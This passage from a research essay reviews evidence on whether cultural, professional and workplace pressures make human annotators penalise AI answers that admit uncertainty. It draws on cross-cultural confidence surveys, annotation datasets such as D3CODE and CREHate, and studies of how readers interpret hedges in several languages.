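Karlsson and Allwood (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments*, studied a related kind of admission in a web survey of 600 people in each of China, India and Sweden. The six questions included whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous and whether the polar ice will melt within 500 years. Participants could choose "yes", "no", "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows" or "nobody can answer that question". They then rated their confidence in their choice.

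On all six questions, the Swedes were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to say that nobody could answer. They were also less confident in their choices on every question except one about nuclear waste.

Saying that nobody can answer a question resembles admitting ignorance, but it is a claim about the state of human knowledge, and the person making it may be quite sure of it. The option that came closest to a personal admission was "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows". Karlsson and Allwood grouped it with "yes" and "no" because all three imply that an answer exists. So a Chinese participant who admitted ignorance in this way on all six questions would have counted towards the finding that Chinese people consider questions answerable.

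The finding is relevant to AI training when a model answers that scientists can't yet say. If a user asks whether the polar ice will melt within 500 years, an annotator who believes that somebody must know could mark down such a reply as a failure to find the answer. The annotator could then penalize honest uncertainty because of a mistaken belief about science, even without disapproving of people who admit uncertainty.

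The samples also differed in ways other than nationality. Women made up 72% of the Swedish group and 19% of the Indian one. The Swedes had volunteered for psychological research, the Chinese came through a marketing research firm, and the Indians came from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic also found some of its early annotators. The Indian participants answered in English. Swedes may also not be typical of Western countries. In a 1981 study that Yates and colleagues cite, 93% of American drivers thought they were more skilful than the median driver in the room, compared with 69% of Swedish drivers.

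Opinion surveys often include a "don't know" option, but a high rate of "don't know" answers in one country may reflect caution or boredom as much as willingness to admit ignorance. People may choose the option to avoid a politically risky question or to finish the survey faster, and some interviewers press harder for an answer than others.

Questions about things that don't exist avoid part of this problem, because anyone who claims to know them is wrong. In 2012, PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, asked students how familiar they were with a list of mathematical concepts, including three invented ones such as "declarative fraction". *Bullshitters* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) compared the answers of more than 40,000 students in nine English-speaking countries. Students in the United States and Canada were the most likely to claim knowledge of the invented concepts, and students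 in Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland were the least likely. Boys claimed more knowledge than girls, as did students from richer families compared with those from poorer ones.

These countries share a language and much of their culture, so the usual contrast between East and West can't explain the differences. A norm could explain them if students in some places feel more pressure to seem knowledgeable. But students answering a questionnaire have no audience to impress, and some may have confused an invented term with a real one, since "declarative fraction" sounds like something a teacher might have mentioned.

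### Uncertainty avoidance and face

Two ideas from cross-cultural research are often used to explain why people in some countries might be reluctant to admit ignorance. One is uncertainty avoidance, which is how uncomfortable people in a society are with ambiguity. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on it, starting with surveys of IBM's employees. The surveys asked about workplace rules, stress and staying with an employer, not about admitting ignorance.

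Uncertainty avoidance could make people either more or less willing to admit ignorance. Someone who hates ambiguity might insist on a definite answer, even a doubtful one, or might refuse to guess because a guess could turn out to be wrong.

Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance are 92 for Japan, 46 for the United States, 40 for India, 30 for China and 29 for Sweden. In the 1989 quiz, the Japanese were about as overconfident as the Americans, and the Chinese were much more overconfident than both. If uncertainty avoidance led people to claim certainty, the Japanese should have been far more overconfident than the Americans, and the Chinese somewhat less. China and Sweden have almost the same score, yet they differed on every one of Karlsson and Allwood's questions. Italy scores 75, but the Italian fertility doctors whom Menichetti and colleagues filmed said "I don't know" about once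 every 11 minutes.

Country scores could hide a link between cultural values and overconfidence that exists among individuals, so Hoffmann and Anwar measured each participant's own values with a questionnaire. They found that overconfidence was related to power distance, which concerns how people regard unequal power. Among Americans, it was also related to masculinity, Hofstede's term for valuing assertiveness over modesty. They report no link between overconfidence and uncertainty avoidance.

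The other idea is face, a person's standing in the eyes of others. It is closer to a norm, because people lose face only when others disapprove. Karlsson and Allwood suggest that concern for face may have made their Chinese and Indian participants less willing to say that a question has no answer. They also cite research linking concern for face to uncertainty avoidance, but they measured neither.

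Their own survey fits this explanation poorly. Participants answered anonymously online, where they had little face to lose. And someone worried about looking ignorant might have chosen "nobody can answer that question" more often, since it puts everyone else in the same position, much as a doctor might prefer "Medicine has no explanation for this" to "I don't know".

Concern for face can also encourage people to admit ignorance. An engineer who confidently gives the wrong answer in a meeting may lose more standing than one who offers to check. Which of them loses more depends on who is listening and whether the listeners will find out that the answer was wrong, and that can vary between two offices in the same city.

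Two analysts, Pollock and Chen, came closest to describing such a norm in practice. They tried to introduce formal decision analysis in China in the 1980s, on a project about pollution in the Huangpu River, and remarked that it was "particularly uncomfortable for our Chinese colleagues to accept uncertainty" (quoted by Yates and colleagues). This is an outsider's impression of one project, and planners who have to justify a large public investment may dislike uncertainty in any country. But it concerns professionals doing their jobs, which few of the quizzes and surveys do.

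### What an annotator's nationality predicts

Even where two countries differ in average confidence, the confidence levels of individuals in them overlap heavily. In Burns and Luo's study, average confidence on two-option questions was 71.9% in the English group and 66.3% in the East Asian-language group, but individuals typically differed from their group's average by around 14 points. If confidence was roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen English speaker would have been more confident than a randomly chosen student from the other group only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had not differed.

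In the other studies, too, country explained little of the variation between participants. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' experiment, population, type of test, money and timing together explained about 3% of the variation in how far students misjudged their rank. Karlsson and Allwood's test statistics for their smallest and largest differences imply that country accounted for 1% to 6% of the variation in whether people said a question had no answer.

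Small average differences between countries can still affect a reward model, because it is trained on thousands of pooled choices. If annotators in one country were slightly more likely to reject hedged answers and they did most of the work, the data would lean toward unhedged answers, even though nationality would be a poor guide to any one annotator's choices. The studies of confidence can't show whether such a lean exists, since a person who is overconfident about their own knowledge may still accept hedged answers from a chatbot. Evidence that hedging habits differ between languages, or that annotators' use of a "don't understand" label differs between regions, is more closely related to annotation work.

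Annotators are also not typical of people in their countries. They work online, often in English, and many have degrees. An Egyptian software engineer who grades code for an American company may have more in common with a colleague in Toronto than with the average Egyptian. Before the empathy test, the East Asian Canadians in the coin experiment placed themselves much as the European Canadians did, and unlike the students in Japan.

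Weber and Morris question whether culture is a fixed trait that people carry everywhere. They note that differences between countries appear in some situations and not others, and that people's responses to questionnaires about their personal values have explained these differences poorly. They summarize research by Zou and colleagues in which people followed their culture's typical way of judging because of what they believed others around them thought, rather than because of how they saw themselves.

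That is close to Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people conform because of what they expect from others. It also makes an annotator's behaviour harder to predict from nationality. A Chinese annotator who would never say "I don't know" in front of a manager in Shanghai may believe that anonymous reviewers on an American platform expect something quite different.

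## How often annotators say they do not know

Some annotation tasks include a button for people who can't answer, and there are records of how often annotators in different countries press it. These records are more relevant to the question than any quiz, because the annotators were doing the kind of work that goes into building AI. But they are evidence about only part of the third link, because they show how annotators treat their own ignorance, not how they treat a chatbot's.

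### Who says "I do not understand this message"

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments written in English. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale and could choose "I do not understand this message" instead. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, with more than 500 annotators in each.

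| Region | Average share of comments "not understood" | Standard deviation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 6% | 9 points |
| Western Europe | 6% | 9 points |
| Oceania | 6% | 10 points |
| Indian cultural sphere | 4% | 8 points |
| Arab culture | 3% | 6 points |
| Latin America | 3% | 6 points |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 2% | 7 points |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2% | 5 points |

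An average of 6% is between two and three comments out of 40, and 2% is less than one. The differences are small, but each of the top three regions differed significantly from each of the other five. Men chose the option for 3% of comments and women for 5%. People aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people.

The different proportions of men and women explain very little of the gap between the regions. Women made up 59% of the North American group and 41% of the Sub-Saharan African one. The sexes differed by two points, so the imbalance would account for only about 0.4 of the four points between the regions.

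Weaker English can't explain the pattern by itself, because it would produce the opposite one. People in Brazil or Egypt should come across more English comments they can't follow than people in North America, yet annotators in their regions chose the option half as often. Participants had to say that they read and wrote English very well, and Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed any of five test questions about plainly harmless comments. Those checks probably narrowed the differences in comprehension, but they are unlikely to have made North Americans the group that understood least.

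A norm against admitting ignorance would fit these figures if it were stronger outside the West and among men. But the English requirement also gives second-language readers a reason to avoid answering "I do not understand". Having just claimed excellent English to get paid work, they may worry that this answer will make the claim look false, whereas it would not cast doubt on an Australian's English. The pay was also above the local market rate everywhere, which gave people a reason to please the researchers, perhaps most of all where well-paid online work is scarce.

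Some people may also not have noticed that they hadn't understood. A less fluent reader may get the gist of a comment and assume there is nothing more to it, when a fluent reader could tell that it is garbled or refers to something outside the text. That would be overconfidence, and the quiz studies found more overconfidence in China than in the United States.

The wording of the option is also ambiguous. "I do not understand this message" can mean that the reader has missed something or that the message makes no sense. Fox's medical students similarly couldn't tell gaps in their own knowledge from gaps in medical knowledge. *GRASP* (2023), which uses the same data to analyze disagreement between groups of annotators, describes the option as "Unsure", but an annotator could understand every word and still be unsure how offensive the comment was.

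Individuals varied much more than regions did. The standard deviations are all larger than the averages, so many annotators hardly used the option and a minority used it a lot. The published figures imply that region accounted for only about 4% or 5% of the variation between annotators.

Davani and colleagues left these answers out of the rest of their analysis. They note that many annotation projects discard such answers or never collect them. If so, the people who most readily admit confusion have slightly less influence on the final labels, and anyone who trains a model on those labels never sees the admissions.

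### The reverse result for Americans

In another project, North Americans were less willing to admit that they couldn't answer, which suggests that they aren't more willing in general. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built the CREHate dataset by recruiting 1,061 annotators in five countries to label 1,580 online posts as "Hate", "Non-hate" or "I don't know". Of these posts, 150 came from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, and the rest came from an older, mostly American collection. The table shows the average percentage of "I don't know" answers per post.

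| Posts | Australian annotators | British | Singaporean | South African | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| From Australia | 4.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| From Britain | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| From Singapore | 8.8 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| From South Africa | 14.0 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Among the posts from these four countries, annotators said "I don't know" least often about those from their own. Australians said it nearly three times as often about South African posts as about Australian ones. That gap is bigger than any between countries in the top row, so familiarity with the subject seems to matter more than nationality.

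The Americans are the exception. Some of the South African posts were about local politics, such as one that called the EFF, a political party, a terrorist organization. Americans are unlikely to know much more about South African parties than Australians do, but they said "I don't know" about a quarter as often. They were probably more willing to guess.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the way they recruited the Americans is responsible. They found annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa through Prolific, a website for research participants, and those in Singapore through the company Tictag. For the United States they used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and accepted only "Masters", workers given a special status by Amazon for their record on the site. Employers there can reject a submission, and the worker then usually goes unpaid and their approval rating falls. Many employers accept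 only workers with a high rating. Masters have had a long time to learn what gets work rejected.

In this project, the instructions warned annotators that the researchers might reject their work if they did not take part "faithfully", and gave repeated "I don't know" answers as the example. A second page told them to choose "hate" or "non-hate" as far as possible. This pressure against admitting ignorance comes from an employer's written rule and does not depend on colleagues' disapproval.

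Annotators chose "I don't know" more often on posts that divided annotators within a country and less often on posts that they all considered hateful. So these answers reflected some real doubt, even though the option came with a warning.

Because Lee and colleagues used only one platform in each country, their figures can't separate the effect of being American from that of being a Mechanical Turk Master. Americans ranked last for admitting ignorance in CREHate, but their region ranked joint first in D3CODE, so a fixed national attitude is an unlikely explanation. Age doesn't help explain the American result either. Only 3% of the Americans in CREHate were under 30, compared with 74% of the South Africans, but in D3CODE older people admitted confusion more often. However, the two projects used different questions and worded the options differently, and people may find it harder to say "I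 don't know" than "I do not understand this message". A direct test would recruit Americans through both Prolific and Mechanical Turk and give them the same posts.

### "Unsure" and "About the same"

Two other projects let annotators avoid a definite answer, and both report that few did. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States check 350 chatbot conversations for safety problems. The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions, such as whether the chatbot's last reply contained misinformation. After the researchers removed 19 people for careless work, about 6% of the overall verdicts were "unsure".

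This 6% is not comparable with the 6% in D3CODE, because an overall verdict counted as "unsure" if the annotator chose that option for at least one of the 16 questions and never answered "yes". One "unsure" answer therefore counted the same as 16, and an annotator who answered "unsure" 15 times and "yes" once was not counted as unsure.

In the same project, 93 people in India and 80 in the United States annotated a larger set of 990 conversations. These counts include careless workers who were later removed. This is close to the comparison needed here, because everyone judged a chatbot's answers under the same rules. Aroyo and colleagues don't report an "unsure" rate for either country, but they have released the data and the annotators' locations, so other researchers could calculate it.

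Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 annotators to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Annotators could also answer "About the same", and did so in 7% of about 23,000 votes. That is low, given that the researchers deliberately made some of the 2,262 dilemmas ambiguous and annotators often disagreed about which action was better. Most people evidently had a preference or were willing to state one.

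But "About the same" is a judgment about the two actions, and an annotator can be quite certain of it. Someone who had no idea what to advise would have had no button for saying so. The annotators were mostly in the United States and Britain, and Taubenfeld and colleagues do not give separate rates for each country.

Each "About the same" counted as half a vote for each action. The result is therefore 50% whether ten annotators all think the two actions are equally good, or five are sure of one and five are sure of the other. The individual votes remain in the dataset, but a model trained only on the percentages could not distinguish shared doubt from firm disagreement.

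### What an admission costs the annotator

Annotators may avoid saying "I don't know" simply because they can't risk losing pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union for workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of the workers whose tasks had an expected completion time felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately.

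The survey also found that 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, while only 30% received any pay for time without work. An annotator who skips a question about heart disease may therefore go unpaid until the next task arrives, while one who guesses gets paid. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier with their jobs than most annotators. The survey also had no question about "unsure" buttons, so it shows that annotators often have a motive to answer when they don't know, but not how often they do so.

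Annotators may also worry about losing their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported in February on a complaint that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company whose staff rate Google's AI products, had silenced workers who discussed their pay and conditions. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors at GlobalLogic and other firms said they had lost their jobs without warning that August. Many of these workers have advanced degrees, so job insecurity extends beyond low-skilled crowd work. Neither dispute was about annotators who admitted ignorance, but people who fear dismissal have good reason to avoid seeming incompetent.

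### When Gemini's annotators had to stop skipping

Sometimes the employer does not let annotators skip tasks outside their expertise. GlobalLogic used to tell annotators rating answers from Google's Gemini to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise for it, in coding or maths for example. In December 2024 the company passed on a new rule from Google: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Annotators now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes the change, which TechCrunch had uncovered.

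Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that annotators could now skip a task only if it was missing something essential, such as the whole prompt or answer, or contained harmful material that they needed to sign a special consent form to evaluate. A person with no scientific training could no longer skip a specialized question about cardiology. One contractor objected in an internal message that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better".

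Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports Google's reply. Spokesperson Shira McNamara said that annotators also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because annotators were to rate only what they understood. No later change to the rule seems to have become public.

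If Google's account is right, these ratings were used to test Gemini, not to train it directly. They could still have influenced later versions, since developers use tests to decide which changes to keep. The rule required annotators to admit in writing that they didn't know the subject, and then to give a score anyway. That note is useful only if whoever uses the score also reads it, because the score alone doesn't show whether a layperson or a cardiologist rated an answer about cardiology.

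By contrast, OpenAI had generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip what they couldn't judge. The number of skipped tasks at either company would therefore reflect its guidelines more than its annotators. The number at GlobalLogic presumably fell that December, even though its annotators' professions and nationalities had stayed the same.

### Answers from people with no opinion

An annotator who has to answer will produce a label even without a judgement behind it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers often mistake such answers for preferences. They draw on earlier survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, as if they had no opinion to report. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed survey results.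 One explanation is that people without an opinion answer anyway, either to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant. Only the second motive resembles a norm against admitting ignorance.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two datasets of people's judgements about AI. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' replies out of 100, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. In 14 others, such as one with a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, the annotator seemed to judge the reply by a different standard each time.

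In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When the same person scored two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

When the researchers then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. Inconsistent annotators had rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average, so their answers did not cancel out as random errors would. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by hiring a different kind of person, although small effects remain possible.

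The 18.6% shows how much the results depend on whom the researchers count, not what share of people had no opinion. Some of the people they removed may have held sincere views that they found hard to put on a scale. Part of the 13-point gap could also be arithmetic, because an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Harsh annotators can therefore look more reliable than they are.

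Carelessness could also explain the inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the kind of content. They did not compare a group that had an "unsure" button with one that didn't, so we can't tell from their results how many of the unstable answers the button would have prevented. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

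Forced answers could create a preference for unhedged wording even if nobody objected to admissions of ignorance. Take the hundred annotators who chose "The scaphoid" over "It's probably the scaphoid" by 60 to 40. Suppose 60 of them know their anatomy and split 30 to 30. The other 40 have no idea which bone it is and would have skipped the task if they could. They choose the unhedged answer by 30 to 10 because it sounds as if the writer knew. The total is still 60 to 40, so the reward model scores the unhedged answer higher. If those 40 had been given an "unsure" button and pressed it, the two answers would have scored the same.

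## How annotators read and judge uncertain answers

An annotator who sees "It's probably the scaphoid" has to work out how much doubt "probably" expresses and then decide whether that doubt counts against the answer. Annotators can differ at either step. If two of them understand "probably" differently, they may label the answer differently even if they agree on how a good assistant should handle doubt.

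### Hedges in seven languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measured how people read such phrases in seven languages. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence. Ten native speakers of each language then read 80 of the answers. For each answer, they used two sliders to mark how confident the AI seemed, as a range from the lowest to the highest chance of being right. They were told to ignore whether the answer was actually right.

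The table gives the average positions of the sliders, with all four levels of confidence combined.

| Language | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Annotators kept, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 47% | 69% | 10 |
| Mandarin | 41% | 66% | 8 |
| Hindi | 39% | 68% | 7 |
| English | 39% | 61% | 10 |
| French | 37% | 63% | 10 |
| German | 37% | 61% | 10 |
| Japanese | 34% | 60% | 9 |

Readings differed across the seven languages most for the least and most confident phrases, and only slightly for moderately confident ones. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident phrases as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did. Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less confident than everyone else did.

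GPT-5 mini wrote these phrases separately in each language rather than translating them, so its least confident Italian phrases may have been stronger than its least confident English ones. The researchers checked samples in English and Italian by hand, but for the other languages they relied on translating the phrases back into English.

The study's screening of annotators may also have affected its results. It excluded people whose lowest estimate for a very confident phrase was below 40%, or whose highest estimate for a very doubtful phrase was above 60%. This catches careless annotators, but it also removes anyone who sincerely reads the phrases in an unusual way. The rule excluded three Hindi speakers, two Mandarin speakers and one Japanese speaker, but nobody from the four European languages. The real differences between languages may therefore be larger than the published ones.

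Speakers of the same language disagreed too. For about 11% of the phrases, and 25% of the Japanese ones, the annotators' ranges split into two groups that did not overlap. One phrase that divided Japanese speakers means "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some apparently took the two hedges together to mean almost no confidence, and others low or moderate confidence.

### The same people in two languages

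When a study compares Italian speakers with Japanese speakers, the two groups may differ in more than language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, avoided this problem by testing bilingual people in both of their languages. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later.

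Participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. For French and German, the researchers found no significant difference in how people treated hedges. They suggest that Japanese speakers discount hedges because they hear them so often. If people say "I think" even when they are sure, listeners learn not to take it as a sign of doubt. GPT-4o seemed to follow the same pattern. When the researchers prompted it to express its confidence, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, compared with about 4% of its English expressions.

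But discounting hedges can't be the whole explanation, because participants also relied more on boosted answers in Japanese, accepting 79% of them compared with an average of 66% in English across all the bilingual groups. They may have trusted the AI more in Japanese. The choice of phrases may also have contributed, since the researchers picked weak phrases separately for each language. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases included "It could be" in English and a phrase meaning "I think it's" in Japanese, which sounds less doubtful.

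The two studies measured different responses to Japanese boosters, which may be why their findings seem to disagree. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI sounded, and found that Japanese speakers heard less confidence in boosters. Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use the AI's answer, and found that bilingual people relied more on answers with boosters. A reader can hear some doubt in an answer and still accept it, especially in a language where speakers often express doubt to be polite. Annotators' labels depend on both judgements, so neither study's results are enough to predict them.

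### How a different reading becomes a different label

Suppose a project's guidelines tell annotators to reject any answer that sounds less than 50% sure. An annotator in Milan reads an Italian hedge as 55% and accepts the answer. An annotator in Manchester reads the closest English hedge as 45% and rejects it. Both followed the rule, and neither objects to expressions of doubt. A researcher who looked only at the labels might wrongly attribute the British annotator's harsher judgment to a British norm. To avoid this, the researcher could ask annotators what percentage they think each phrase means, then compare annotators who gave similar percentages.

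Readers in one country can also react very differently to phrases with nearly the same meaning. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people in the United States the task that Rathi and colleagues later adapted, with 106 different openings. The table shows how many people would have relied on an answer with each opening.

| Opening words | Share who would rely on the answer |
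|---|---|
| I know it's | 100% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I don't know, maybe it's | 4% |

Each person accounts for four percentage points, so small gaps mean little. But the gap between "pretty certain" and "pretty sure" is seven people, and the gap between "likely" and "probable" is 11. The awkward grammar of "It is probable it's" may have put some people off.

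Participants relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on boosted ones 89% of the time. They evidently read answers with no expression of confidence as confident. An annotator who compares "The scaphoid" with "It's probably the scaphoid" may therefore feel that only the first writer knows the answer.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could learn how well an AI's hedges predicted whether its answers were right. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a complete answer, decided whether to rely on it, and then found out whether it was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look it up.

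When the AI expressed confidence in all its right answers and hedged all its wrong ones, participants made the best choice 97% of the time. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which raised this figure. Even so, participants clearly used the hedges as information, and the scoring rewarded them for rejecting hedged answers.

Other participants played with an AI that gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the last 30 rounds its wording was perfectly reliable again, but these participants still made the best choice only 86% of the time. When the AI instead hedged five right answers early on, participants recovered fully and made the best choice 98% of the time. Annotators seldom get such feedback, so they have little chance to learn when a model's hedges are informative.

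### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

People's willingness to rely on an answer is different from their judgment of it in an annotation task. For direct evidence about these judgments, Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges and boosters in four datasets of preference pairs that were used to train an open reward model that scored hedged answers lowest. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, including one from the summarization project described earlier. The third was Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies, and the fourth was "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise".

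| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contained a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so these figures imply that a text with a hedge lost about 53% of the time and a text with a booster about 52% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

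The figures support only part of that conclusion. Boosted texts did about as badly against plain ones as hedged texts did, which suggests that annotators slightly preferred answers that didn't mention confidence. Only the comparison between boosted and hedged texts shows that annotators penalized doubt specifically.

The size of the penalty is also slightly unclear. The split between plain and hedged texts was about 52 to 48 if "9% less often" is a relative difference, or about 55 to 45 if it means nine percentage points. Both are more even than the 60 to 40 split in the invented example of the hundred annotators and the wrist bone.

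Even this small penalty may not be a reaction to the hedges. The texts were not matched pairs, so a hedged text could also have been less accurate or less complete than its rival. When Zhou and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of those with boosters. If the datasets had a similar gap, annotators who always chose the more accurate text would have rejected hedged texts more often, even without noticing the hedges.

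Another problem is that the researchers compiled their list of search phrases from models' answers to questions, but some of the datasets they searched contain other kinds of text. In a summary, for example, "it is possible" may report the original writer's doubts, and an annotator could reject the summary for misstating them.

The results may also only partly reflect human judgments, because the title of the fourth dataset suggests that a computer generated at least part of it. Zhou and colleagues combined the four datasets in their published figures, so the human annotators' contribution is hard to isolate. They also did not analyse the annotators' professions or nationalities. Their result is evidence for part of the third link, that labels slightly penalize uncertainty, but it can't show that a professional or national norm is the reason.

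### When annotators have the right answer in front of them

A small experiment with matched answers found no penalty for expressing uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a test of whether LLM judges can ignore hedges and boosters when they mark answers. The researchers also had people do part of the test for comparison.

The researchers took 100 answers to factual questions and prepared a plain, a boosted and a hedged version of each. Nine proficient English speakers, recruited through a university's online community, marked the answers as correct or incorrect, with three people marking each version. They saw the correct answer next to each one and were instructed to use it. In one example, the question was who wrote "It's Gonna Take a Lot of Love" and the correct answer was Neil Young. The AI's answer used the word "confident" in saying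 that Neil Young and Randy Newman wrote it together.

| | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Each group of three made 300 judgements, so the difference of 0.3 points in accuracy is one judgement. Annotators agreed somewhat less about hedged answers, but the researchers still call the agreement substantial. They conclude that people judge whether an answer is correct and are not biased by its wording.

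With nine annotators, the experiment could have missed a modest bias. If the 300 judgements in each group were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, too wide to rule out a penalty as small as the one Zhou and colleagues found. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of bias, because someone who distrusts hedges will wrongly reject some right answers but also catch more wrong ones, and the two effects partly cancel out. However, about 85% of the answers in this part of EMBER were right, so a strong distrust of hedges should still have lowered overall accuracy.

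The hedges were also unusually easy for the annotators to ignore, because someone who can see that the correct answer is Neil Young does not need to know how sure the AI was.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Annotators seem to rely more on tone when they don't have the correct answer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models a hidden instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of annotators then looked for errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

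Annotators found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also disliked a cautious tone and mistook it for inaccuracy. They thought cautious answers contained factual errors more often than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found errors in cautious answers less often. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

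Assertive answers also got higher scores for quality, and the correlation was strong (0.68). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect is unclear, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good. Cohere's Command 52B scored as well as other models while sounding less assertive, so a model can get a good rating without sounding sure of itself.

These answers, too, differed in content as well as tone. When the researchers asked Command 52B for a cautious answer about sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how ordinary gin is made. An annotator could mark this answer down for lacking a recipe, whatever its tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their comparison of error rates, so refusals don't explain why annotators saw too many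 errors in cautious answers.

In another part of the study, annotators checked 900 answers for ten types of error, while a separate group scored their quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake. This is about as close as the study comes to testing "I don't know". It suggests that not attempting an answer lowers a model's score more than getting a fact wrong, perhaps partly because annotators overlook many factual mistakes. However, the penalty may have nothing to do with ignorance, since anyone who asks for a product description has good reason to be annoyed by a refusal.

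The researchers also included some answers to the wrong prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments. A hedge in the first sentence could have the same effect. An annotator irritated by the hedge may judge the rest of the answer more harshly, and the resulting label would appear to be about factual accuracy.

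### Disagreements about style and refusals

The averages in these studies can hide sharp disagreements between annotators. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had previously released only combined judgements. Four people judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five did so in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where they had only slight preferences.

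Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause.

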